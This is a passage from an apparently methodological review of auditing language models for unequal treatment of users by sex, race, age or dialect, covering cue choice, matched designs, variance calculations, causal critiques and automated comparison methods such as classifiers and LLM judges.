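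*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this work with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and added a second collection of conversations. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342. On yes-or-no questions, the most distant groups got different answers to at most about two in 50. Yet switching from one conversation to another could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

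As a manipulation check, they also asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to infer users' characteristics from the conversations. It scored 68.4 out of 100 on ethnicity, lower than the 73.2 it would have scored by always guessing the most common group. Since a model's internal activity may contain information that doesn't appear in its output, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict users' characteristics from the internal activity of Llama and Gemma. The probes mostly beat guessing, but not by much.

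The topic of the conversation predicted advice far better than the user's group did. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by about $1,500 on average when they had discussed the same topic and by about $1,680 when they had discussed different topics. Whether the two users belonged to the same group changed these figures by $25 at most. But younger people talked about job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. A young user can therefore get a lower recommendation even if the model has not inferred the user's age, so training the model to ignore age might not remove the disadvantage.

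### Clean labels or realistic cues

A stated label changes little else in the prompt, but real users seldom provide one. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue that such artificial cues may exaggerate how much models adapt to a user's identity. They collected 10.5 million replies from seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. They signalled identity through names or labels, placed in the system prompt or the user's message, and through earlier conversations, written by people or by a language model.

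One study tested for significant differences by sex, race or age on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons for each signal of identity. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24, human conversations in 9, and labels in the user's message in 20. On two tasks, human conversations and labels produced opposite patterns for Black and white users.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model takes a user's statement of identity as a sign that the user wants an answer tailored to that identity. This is plausible, and it would make a label in the user's message a poor substitute for a name. But their human conversations are also an imperfect benchmark, because the study used only five per group and did not control the topics. A significant difference may therefore come from those particular conversations.

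Across all tasks, Weeber and colleagues found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, higher than those of Tonneau and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. Some questions get a "yes" under almost any cue, which produces a high correlation even if the cues have unrelated effects. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue, so their correlations are the better test of whether two cues change the answers in the same way.

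Dialect is a more realistic signal than a stated identity, but it changes the request itself. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two by asking Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. Qwen always answered, but Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the Black user than for the white one when the prompt stated the user's identity. The gap nearly vanished when the prompt used dialect instead.

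Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of race, but their counts suggest that part of the cause is simpler. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times for the stated Black user, an average of 424 times each for the stated white and Singaporean users, and 95 times when the prompt was in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the increase therefore came from adding a personal introduction, whichever group it named. The introduction also contained the words "I need help with this", which may have made the sentence fragment look like an incomplete request. The extra failures for the Black user still need an explanation, but this comparison of label and dialect is also a comparison of prompts with and without an introduction.

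Researchers also disagree about whether naming a group reduces or increases bias. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when it only quoted text in African American English. They adapted the matched guise, an older sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge a speaker from recordings in different dialects. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets that expressed the same intent in African American English and in standard English. The models rated the African American English versions lower on traits including politeness, but here the gap grew when the prompt named the dialect. The labels may explain part of the conflict, since Kondapally and colleagues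 named the dialect and not the writer's race. Their experiment also measured how models judge a text, and a model that rates a tweet as rude may still answer its writer politely.

As with distinctive and typical names, the choice of cue should depend on what the auditor wants to know. A label is best for detecting bias, because the model will almost certainly register it. To measure the service people actually get, the auditor needs the cues a real system would receive, along with whatever else those cues convey. For a library's email service, these are signatures and perhaps role tags. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each one separately, and checking what each adds to the prompt besides identity. It seems sensible to include a label too, as a benchmark, because finding no difference with either names or labels is a much stronger null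 result than finding none with names alone.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to courtesy. Tonneau and colleagues told the models to answer only "yes", "no" or a number, as did Kearney and colleagues, so the replies had no greetings, hedges or thanks to compare. Weeber and colleagues included one task with longer replies, but scored them only for their stance on political issues. Haq and Saldías quote one reply that differs in tone. When the user was a Black sales executive, a reply about anarchism in Algeria ended with "Good luck with your sales work", while the replies they quote for the white and Singaporean sales executives kept to the subject. This is a single example, and another run might have produced the same remark for any user.

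## What must stay fixed between matched prompts, and can identity be changed alone?

Once auditors have chosen a cue, they must ensure that the groups differ in nothing else. In a matched design, they send every request once under each identity and compare the replies request by request. In a randomised design, they draw a request at random for each synthetic user, so the groups get the same mix of requests on average.

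Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) used a matched design in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and sent each one eight times to Llama 3.1 70B and to an early-2024 version of GPT-4. They changed only the opening sentence, which gave the user's age, sex and whether they were US-born or an immigrant, as in "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The 2025 library audit by Wang and colleagues used a randomised design, drawing one of thirty research libraries and one of three questions for each synthetic user. The questions were about a special collection, the name of a sports team or the population of a city in 1963 and 1993.

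### Why pairing reduces noise

Some requests attract more hedges than others, whoever sends them. A matched design removes this variation by subtraction. If *A* and *B* are the scores of the replies to two users who send the same request, then:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is large when the two scores rise and fall together from request to request. Here is an invented example:

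| Hedges per 100 words | User A | User B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a CV | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Preparing for an interview | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Asking for a raise | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Quitting without a new job | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The variances are 3.33 and 3.67, and the covariance is 3.47, so the variance of the difference is 0.07. With four requests, the standard error of the average difference is √(0.07/4), or about 0.13. If the two users had sent different requests, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be √(7/4), or about 1.32. The same gap of 0.5 hedges could then easily arise by chance.

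The example shows an unusually large benefit from pairing because the two columns have a correlation of 0.99. When both users' scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by one minus the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of requests would, and a correlation of zero doesn't reduce it at all. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which applies this arithmetic to comparisons between two models, recommends pairing generally because it adds precision without requiring more requests.

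A large randomised design can still work well. With 1,250 women and 1,250 men, the shares who ask the team-name question will typically differ by about 1.9 percentage points. Even if Llama-3.1 8B wrote "Dear" in every answer to that question and in no other answer, this imbalance would create a gap of only about 1.9 points, while the gap between women and men in the library audit was about 18 points. An auditor can also reduce the noise afterwards by comparing women and men within each question.

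In audits of employers, sending two matched applications for the same job may arouse suspicion and makes the applicants compete with each other. Neither problem arises with a model that keeps no memory between conversations. The best design for auditing such a model may therefore combine random selection with matching, by drawing a question, a library and a role at random and then sending the resulting email under every identity.

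### What to hold constant, and what to record

| Element | What can go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | Small changes in wording can change the reply | Copy the request exactly |
| Position and length of the cue | An opening label may affect the reply more than a signature does | Use the same position and a similar length for every group |
| System prompt | Instructions about role or manner affect courtesy | Keep it identical and publish it |
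| Model version | The provider may replace the model behind a product name | Request a dated version |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | They change how often the model picks its less likely wordings | Use the settings of the real service and report them |
| Date and order | An update during the audit may affect one group more than another | Send the groups' prompts in random order and log the times |
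| Output format | A length limit may cut off the closing line | Use the same limit and count the truncated replies |
| Stored memory | Details of one synthetic user may carry over to the next | Start a new conversation with memory turned off |

Sending the prompts in random order avoids the flaw of the 2005 library study, which used each name in a different week. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report their GPT-4 version and their test period, 20 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, so others can at least tell which model the results describe.

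If a model failed more often for one group, comparing the remaining replies would be misleading, and the failures themselves would be a difference in service. After removing duplicates and failed attempts, Wang and colleagues had 2,500 usable replies from each of five models but only 1,976 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe the groups as balanced after these losses.

### Repeated replies

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues collected one reply per prompt from each model. If GPT-4 hedges once to a young man and not at all to an older woman with the same request, the stated identity may have caused the difference, or the model may have happened to pick different words. Distinguishing these explanations for a given request requires repeated replies to both prompts. The researchers write that their paired design controls for "prompt content and model variability", but pairing removes only the variation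 between requests.

An average over many requests can still reveal an effect, because random differences tend to cancel out. With *N* requests and *K* replies to each prompt, the variance of the average difference is:

(τ² + 2σ²/*K*) / *N*

Here σ² is the variance among replies to the same prompt, and τ² is the variance of the true identity effect across requests. Suppose σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.1. With 30 requests and one reply to each prompt, the standard error is 0.26. Collecting ten replies to each prompt reduces it to 0.10, while using 300 requests with one reply to each prompt reduces it to 0.08. For the same number of replies, new requests therefore make the estimated average effect more precise than repeats do, but repeats are needed to show which requests produce the difference.

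The main result of Amiri-Margavi and colleagues shows how little evidence single replies can provide. They describe their hedging scores as rates per 100 words, but every average they report is a multiple of one thirtieth, as it would be if they had counted hedges per reply. On that reading, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in its 30 replies to older US-born women and 22 in its 30 replies to younger US-born men. The finding that GPT-4 is more tentative with young men therefore rests on a difference of ten hedges. This was one of the most extreme of 28 comparisons, and they did not correct for the number of tests.

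Lowering the temperature makes replies more repeatable, and Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used 0.2 for this reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. In an audit of tone, doing so could exaggerate or hide a difference that users encounter at the service's normal setting. Suppose that at that setting a model opens with "Dear" in 52% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men, and with "Hello" in the rest. Near a temperature of zero it would always pick the likelier greeting, so every woman and no man would get "Dear". If the shares were 70% and 55%, everyone would get "Dear" and the gap would vanish.

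### Control edits

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that results from testing one model twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. An auditor therefore needs to know how much replies differ when identity stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model when there is no true effect to find.

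In an audit of names, rerunning the same prompt is too weak a control because it captures the randomness of the replies but not the effect of changing the text. A better control replaces the name with another from the same group. Suppose that, across thousands of replies to each name, "Dear" appears in 62% of replies to Emily, 56% to Anne, 54% to Lakisha and 60% to Aisha. Comparing only Emily with Lakisha would suggest an effect of race of 8 points. But changing the name within either group moves the result by 6 points, and the averages for the two white names and the two Black names are only 2 points apart.

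Prompts that state the user's identity need a control too. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, most of Gemma's extra evasions came from adding a personal introduction, whichever group it named. A suitable control would be an introduction of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the user's favourite colour.

### Why three templates are too few

A user's identity may affect replies to one question and not to another. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some", the difference between Ashley and Anthony disappeared. Thousands of replies to three questions give a precise estimate of the effect for those questions, but not for library emails in general. Suppose the gap between women and men varies across possible questions with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With three questions, this variation alone gives the average gap a standard error of 4.6 points, however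 many replies the auditor collects. With thirty questions, that standard error falls to 1.5 points.

Lutz and colleagues provide further evidence that format matters, although they studied assigned personas. They described the same personas in nine ways, combining three formats with three ways of signalling identity, and wrote two phrasings of each. Models produced less stereotyped self-descriptions when the prompt used an interview format or a name. Testing only one of the nine would have led to a different conclusion about how strongly these models stereotype.

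Adding paraphrases helps less than adding new questions, because ten versions of the Tigers email all share the same topic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. Treating repeated replies to one question as independent can make results look much more certain than they are. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for the repetition can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

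### The cost of a fixed format

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues told both models to reply in about 120 to 150 words and to include recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan. Average reply length for each identity stayed between 146 and 156 words, so differences in length could hardly explain differences in tone. The shared format makes the replies easier to compare and suits an audit of advice.

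The format suits an audit of courtesy less well because it has no place for a greeting or a closing, where a model would naturally show courtesy. Both models averaged less than half a politeness marker per reply for every identity. The example phrases can also inflate the count of polite words. If the model suggests that the user tell a manager "Thank you for considering this", a word count includes the thanks as politeness towards the user, even though they are meant for the manager.

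A length limit may also hide part of the unequal treatment. If a model would otherwise write fuller replies to men, limiting every reply to 150 words can hide that difference. An auditor who wants to know how a service treats people should therefore start with unconstrained replies, then test a fixed format as well.

### Can identity change while everything else stays the same?

Even a perfectly matched pair of prompts rests on the assumption that an auditor can change a user's race or sex and nothing else. Experimenters cannot assign someone a race as they would a drug, so Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements. Researchers can vary one element, though not the whole bundle, for instance by exposing people to a racial cue such as a name.

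Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that matching people on everything but race does not isolate race, because race affects what other facts mean. Suppose a Black and a white job applicant both list a high school diploma. In most large American cities, segregation and neglect have made average school quality very different between Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but that might make the Black applicant look unusual. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a qualification in a racially stratified society.

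*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument about sex. Causal models usually assume modularity, meaning that one cause can be changed without changing the other relationships in the model. In a well-known example from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants to graduate school and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate causes, and holds department fixed to find the direct effect of sex.

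Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the two are not separate. They compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than a cause or effect of it, so removing the belief would not leave Catholicism "on its own". They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in society.

In the career-advice audit, a "younger" professional has usually had less time to gain experience, which could be a good reason for the chatbot to give more cautious advice. The auditor could add "with twenty years' experience" to every prompt, but the users would then differ in a new way, because that much experience is remarkable for a younger professional and ordinary for an older one.

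### How far the "signal" reply succeeds

The usual reply is that an audit measures the effect of a signal, not of an identity. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed a version of this that focuses on other people's perceptions of a person's traits rather than the traits themselves. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that researchers only need to change the signal to what it would have been if the person had belonged to another group, without identifying who perceives race or when.

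Weinberger compares this with selling a genuine painting labelled as a forgery. The painting is still genuine, but the fall in its price shows how much buyers care about authenticity. The experiment works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

This version suits language models better because it is hard to say what a model perceives. For example, OLMo2 never classified users who wrote in dialect as Black, yet dialect changed its advice. The causal claim is also unusually secure because the auditor writes everything the model receives. If the auditor assigns names at random and the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the names caused the difference.

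Attributing an effect of names to race requires further evidence. Weinberger requires the signal to track race reliably, and if a name also suggests class, a difference could be due to either. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about how they perceived the names before using them in the study. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names but which respondents did not perceive that way. The library audits did no such check on their surnames.

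Researchers often try to rule out other inferences by stating more facts. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* describes an experiment by Butler and Broockman in which state legislators might have guessed a letter writer's party from the writer's race. Stating the party in the letter helped separate the effects of race and party. The role tag in the library emails works similarly, because the model doesn't have to infer from the name whether the user is a professor.

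In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that such additions cannot make two people the same in every relevant respect. If a prosecutor reads that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location seems expected for the Black suspect and surprising for the white one. Choosing which facts to equalise therefore requires a judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

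Even facts that have the same meaning for both groups may not be enough. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) builds on a result by Heckman and Siegelman about identical applications. Suppose an employer thinks that two groups are equally good on average but that unstated abilities vary more in one of them. A candidate from the more variable group then has a better chance of exceeding the employer's standard if the application is weak, and a worse chance if it is strong. A gap in callbacks could therefore appear in either direction even if the employer prefers neither group. The same could happen when a model gives yes-or-no advice, but it is a less plausible explanation for why a model leaves out a greeting.

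The signal reply thus supports a claim such as "this model writes 'Dear' more often to users with women's names", but not the claim that sex alone, stripped of its social meaning, caused the difference. This limit matters little for the Tigers email, because the origin of a team's name is the same whoever asks, and nothing that a first name suggests seems to justify a colder greeting. Kohler-Hausmann still calls audits "important and valuable". On this view, they are persuasive because they reflect widely shared moral intuitions about who should receive equal treatment, not because they isolate race.

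The objection is stronger when an audit finds no difference between groups. Real users from different groups may also differ in how they write and what they ask about, and a matched audit removes those differences by design. It would miss the lower salary recommendations that Neplenbroek and colleagues traced to younger people's conversations about job searches, so a model could pass the audit and still give younger people worse advice in practice.

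*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals to avoid the assumption of modularity. The researcher considers what else would have had to be different for someone to belong to another group, instead of changing the group and leaving the rest of the person's history alone. An audit based on this idea would compare realistic requests from each group, with their own wording and topics. It would come closer to measuring the service that each group receives, but the auditor could not tell how much of a gap would remain if everyone had asked the same question.

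## How do automated methods detect that groups received different replies?

The auditor has to compare thousands of replies, often without knowing in advance what might differ. To automate the comparison, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's group from the reply, calculate scores such as similarity or sentiment, or have another language model judge the replies.

### Guessing the group from the reply

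A diagnostic classifier is a simple model that guesses the user's group from the text of a reply alone. The auditor trains it on some of the replies and tests it on the rest. If its accuracy on the test replies is above the chance level (50% for two equal groups, 16.7% for six) by more than luck would explain, the groups' replies must differ somehow.

A classifier needs numbers, so the auditor first turns each reply into a list of word weights. A common method is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its basic form:

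weight = (number of times the word occurs in the reply) × ln(*N*/*n*)

Here *N* is the number of replies and *n* is the number that contain the word. The weight doesn't depend on word order. In a set of 1,000 replies, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero, because ln 1 = 0. A single "Dear" gets 0.69 if half the replies contain it, and a single "census" gets 3.0 if only 50 do.

For their 2025 library audit, Wang and colleagues used the weights of 120 words, or 60 for the two models with the shortest replies. They had collected most models' replies in five runs of 500, so they used five-fold cross-validation, training on four runs and testing on the fifth until each run had been the test set once. They tried three classifiers: logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each word; a small neural network; and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The last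 two can also detect combinations of words.

### The accuracy ceiling

Even a perfect classifier can't identify the group every time if both groups sometimes get the same reply. Let *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) be the probabilities that users in two equally large groups receive reply *x*. The best strategy is to guess whichever group is likelier to receive it, which gives:

best accuracy = ½ Σ max(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*))

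The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. The probabilities in each group add up to 1, so the formula becomes:

best accuracy = ½ + ½TV, where TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no reply ever goes to both groups. In this invented example, replies differ only in their greeting:

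| Greeting | Women | Men | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| "Hello" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| None | 20% | 30% | 30% |

If two groups receive equal numbers of replies, but one group's replies include a greeting ten percentage points more often, a classifier that sees only whether a reply has a greeting does best by guessing the group in which that outcome is more common. The larger shares for the two outcomes add up to 110%, so the classifier's accuracy is at most 55%, only five points above chance.

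Suppose the model also thanks every user in the same words, but in the first sentence for women and the last for men. The two groups never get the same reply, so the ceiling on accuracy rises to 100%. But a TF-IDF classifier still can't do better than 55%, because moving the thanks doesn't change any word count.

A classifier can also miss differences that its word weights could capture. In the 2025 audit, Llama-3.1 8B wrote "Dear" in 66.2% of its replies to women and 48.4% of its replies to men, so guessing "woman" when the word appears and "man" otherwise would be right 58.9% of the time. The best of the three classifiers reached only 55.0%. An accuracy reliably above chance therefore sets a minimum for the difference between groups (TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1), but the difference can be large even when accuracy is near chance.

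The cue also limits how accurately a classifier can tell the groups apart, because the replies to two groups can't differ more, in total variation, than the prompts do. Ambiguous surnames therefore lower the maximum accuracy, however differently the model treats each one.

### Leaks and masking

A classifier may also be accurate for a trivial reason. If every reply opens with the user's first name, the classifier can identify the user's sex almost perfectly, even if the replies are otherwise identical. The titles "Ms." and "Mr." have the same effect. Wang and colleagues masked these titles before training. Their short word lists probably also excluded most names, since each name was rare.

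Masking can also remove evidence. If a model calls women "Ms. Chen" and men just "Chen", deleting the titles hides a real difference in courtesy, one that the 2005 library study counted. Replacing every title with the same placeholder is better, because it hides the user's sex but still shows that the reply used a title. An auditor can report the classifier's accuracy with and without masking. If accuracy falls to chance with masking, the classifier was relying on the masked words, and someone has to decide whether those words matter.

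### Testing a classifier's accuracy

A permutation test estimates how accurate the classifier would be if group made no difference to the replies. The auditor shuffles the group labels at random, then retrains and retests the classifier. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffled accuracies at least as high as the real one, all divided by 1,000. In a matched design, the auditor swaps labels only within pairs and keeps both replies to a request in the same fold. If a pair is split across folds, the classifier may associate the request's topic with one group during training and then misclassify the other reply, which can push accuracy below chance.

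Wang and colleagues instead applied a t-test to the five cross-validation accuracies, which treats them as independent observations. The accuracies are dependent because any two training sets share three of their four runs, and each reply helps train four of the five classifiers.

Five accuracies can also agree closely by luck. Suppose the accuracies in a test of sex are 51.2%, 52.4%, 51.8%, 52.8% and 51.8%. The average is 52%, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.002, which meets the audit's corrected threshold of 0.0028. But 52% accuracy on 2,500 replies is only two standard errors above guessing, a p-value of about 0.05. Such close agreement would occur in about one test in 100, but the audit ran dozens of tests.

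### Similarity, sentiment and toxicity scores

With matched prompts, an auditor can also score the replies directly. LangFair, an open-source toolkit, includes several measures for this. Some count the words or phrases that two replies share. Another converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. LangFair can also compare the replies' sentiment, meaning how positive or negative they are.

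Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied similar measures to speech in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. They synthesised 48 versions of each request, varying the speaker's sex, accent and emotion but not the words. They sent the recordings to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal and used small models to score the replies for similarity and toxicity.

A similarity score needs a baseline, since two replies to the same user also differ. Suppose replies to Emily and replies to Lakisha have an average similarity of 0.90. If pairs of replies to the same name also average 0.90, the name has no visible effect. If those pairs average 0.95, the name has a visible effect, but the score doesn't show who got the better reply.

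Each score also misses some kinds of difference. Embeddings mainly capture the subject of a text, so replacing "Dear Sarah" with "Hello" may hardly change them. Sentiment and toxicity scores can miss differences in subject. When ChatGPT suggested education projects to one user and engineering projects to another, both replies could be equally cheerful and harmless, and would then receive similar scores.

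### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

A language model can compare replies on almost any feature the auditor can describe, including stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues used one as a judge in their study of ChatGPT, released in October 2024 and revised in March 2025. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of which OpenAI has since superseded.

Researchers took 1.1 million English-language requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had made up to 9 January 2024, each the first message of a conversation. GPT-4o sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code, which covered about 30% of traffic. The researchers also drew a random sample from all requests. The models then answered each request again as if the user had a different name. To compare replies by sex, the researchers used 30 very common names, such as Jennifer and Michael. To compare them by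 race, they used 320 names that suggested both a sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups.

To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information from the requests and had GPT-4o read them instead of people. Outsiders can't reproduce the main results because these requests aren't public. When the researchers needed human raters or published examples, they used two public collections of conversations.

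GPT-4o also judged the replies. It was given a request and two replies, without being told which user had received which. It then had to choose which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither.

Random variation can produce apparent stereotypes, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a model suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The reverse has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The net rate is 0.20, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%. It would be zero if the name made no difference.

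### What the judge found

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on the random sample. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it wrote stories, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. An audit the size of the library study would miss rates below 0.1%. If reversed stereotypes are a tenth as common as the others, as they were for GPT-4o mini, the standard error of a 0.1% net rate is about 0.07 percentage points with 2,500 pairs and 0.02 points with 20,000.

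Ratings for race were mostly lower than for gender. Travel was an exception, mainly because of restaurant recommendations. When asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended an Asian fusion restaurant to a user named Quynh and an American one to a user named Carole.

The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred replies. On the tasks they selected, it reduced stereotype rates to roughly 8% to 37% of their earlier levels, depending on the model.

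GPT-4o also rated individual replies on nine criteria, including accuracy and politeness, and its ratings did not differ significantly by sex or race. But comparing pairs of replies directly revealed small differences in style. The researchers showed GPT-4o batches of seven requests with both groups' replies, asked it to list recurring differences, then had it check each one across thousands of pairs. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o mini, showing how often the judge picked each group's reply, with ties split equally.

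| Request | Which reply… | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | has a friendlier tone? | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Company information | has a more formal tone? | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Review of a legal document | uses simpler language? | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Debugging code | is less formal? | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| All requests | uses simpler language? | 52.1% | 47.9% |

These differences all remained significant after correction for the number of features tested, and they point towards simpler, warmer and less formal replies to women. But they are tiny, and someone who assumed that the friendlier piece of career advice had gone to the woman would be right 53.5% of the time. Replies to Asian and Hispanic names were slightly more formal than replies to white names (50.9% and 50.6%), while replies to Black and white names did not differ significantly.

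### Does the judge agree with people?

Eloundou and colleagues asked 454 people to rate about 50 pairs of replies for each type of comparison. The table shows how well the people's average ratings correlated with those of GPT-4o and two other models that the researchers tried as judges.

| Harmful stereotypes about | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
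| Asian and white people | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and white people | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and white people | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's on gender but poorly on Hispanic stereotypes. The researchers conclude that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did, but Llama's correlation with people on Hispanic stereotypes was twice as high as GPT-4o's. That comparison used only 43 pairs. The researchers also chose pairs that covered the full range of GPT-4o's ratings. Most pairs in ordinary traffic would score close to zero, so the correlation there would probably be lower.

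For style, the correlation was only 0.48 on which reply used simpler language and 0.67 on which used more technical terms, so the researchers treat the style results as a proof of concept. The table of styles is therefore weak evidence that women would notice simpler language, though GPT-4o did detect some consistent difference.

The pairs on which GPT-4o and human raters disagreed most show how a judge can go wrong. In one, the user asked what RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means. Jun got the correct answer, while Brady got an invented medical term about flatulence. GPT-4o labelled this with certainty as a harmful stereotype about Asian and white people, but the human raters did not see one. In another, two short biographies of a book lover differed mainly in using "she" for Kimberly and "he" for James. GPT-4o rated the difference 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, and people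 rated it 0.10. Pronouns can therefore reveal the user's sex to a judge, just as "Ms." does to a classifier. This may have inflated the rates for stories, in which GPT-4o mini used female pronouns for the main character more often when the user had a woman's name.

### Reducing judge bias

GPT-4o also tended to prefer one answer regardless of the order of the replies. The researchers therefore showed it every pair in both orders and used the lower of the two probabilities it gave the same conclusion. When they told it which reply had gone to which group, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups from it and replacing users' names in the replies with a placeholder.

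Refusals caused a similar problem because a model sometimes refused one user's request and answered the other's by chance, and GPT-4o, the judge, often labeled the difference harmful. If 1% of replies to each group were random refusals and the judge flagged every mismatch, the standard error with 20,000 pairs would rise from 0.02 to about 0.1 points, as large as the effect. The researchers removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately.

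These precautions don't help if the judge misses a difference. GPT-4o suggested the style differences and then measured them, so the list could contain only differences it could detect. It also comes from the same company as the models it judged, and may share their blind spots. An auditor can reduce this risk by using judges from several companies and having people read a random sample of pairs, including some that were rated equal.

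### Later results from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a newer version of the test, in which the user gives a name at the start of the conversation and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI chose more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. Because these requests are much harder than ordinary traffic, OpenAI divides the resulting score by ten. Lower scores are better, and the results were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so these releases show no clear progress.

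The 2024 rate of below 0.1% came from random requests, so a score of 0.0112 on the new test doesn't mean that bias has increased since then. The new test is better suited to comparing models, but it covers only gender and concentrates on the weaknesses of an old model, and a new model could have different ones. GPT-4o is still the judge, and the published comparison with human raters used replies from much older models.

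### Real products and programming interfaces

Most outside auditors send invented requests through a programming interface (API), which gives them access to a model without the surrounding chatbot product. Eloundou and colleagues' data show two things this approach can miss.

Real traffic shows what people actually ask for. An auditor who tested only job applications would have missed that stories produced the most stereotypes. Real traffic also shows how common each task is, so a company can estimate an overall rate instead of a separate rate for each invented request. Outsiders who lack this data can partly make up for it with public collections of real conversations, which the researchers found to overlap considerably with ChatGPT's private traffic.

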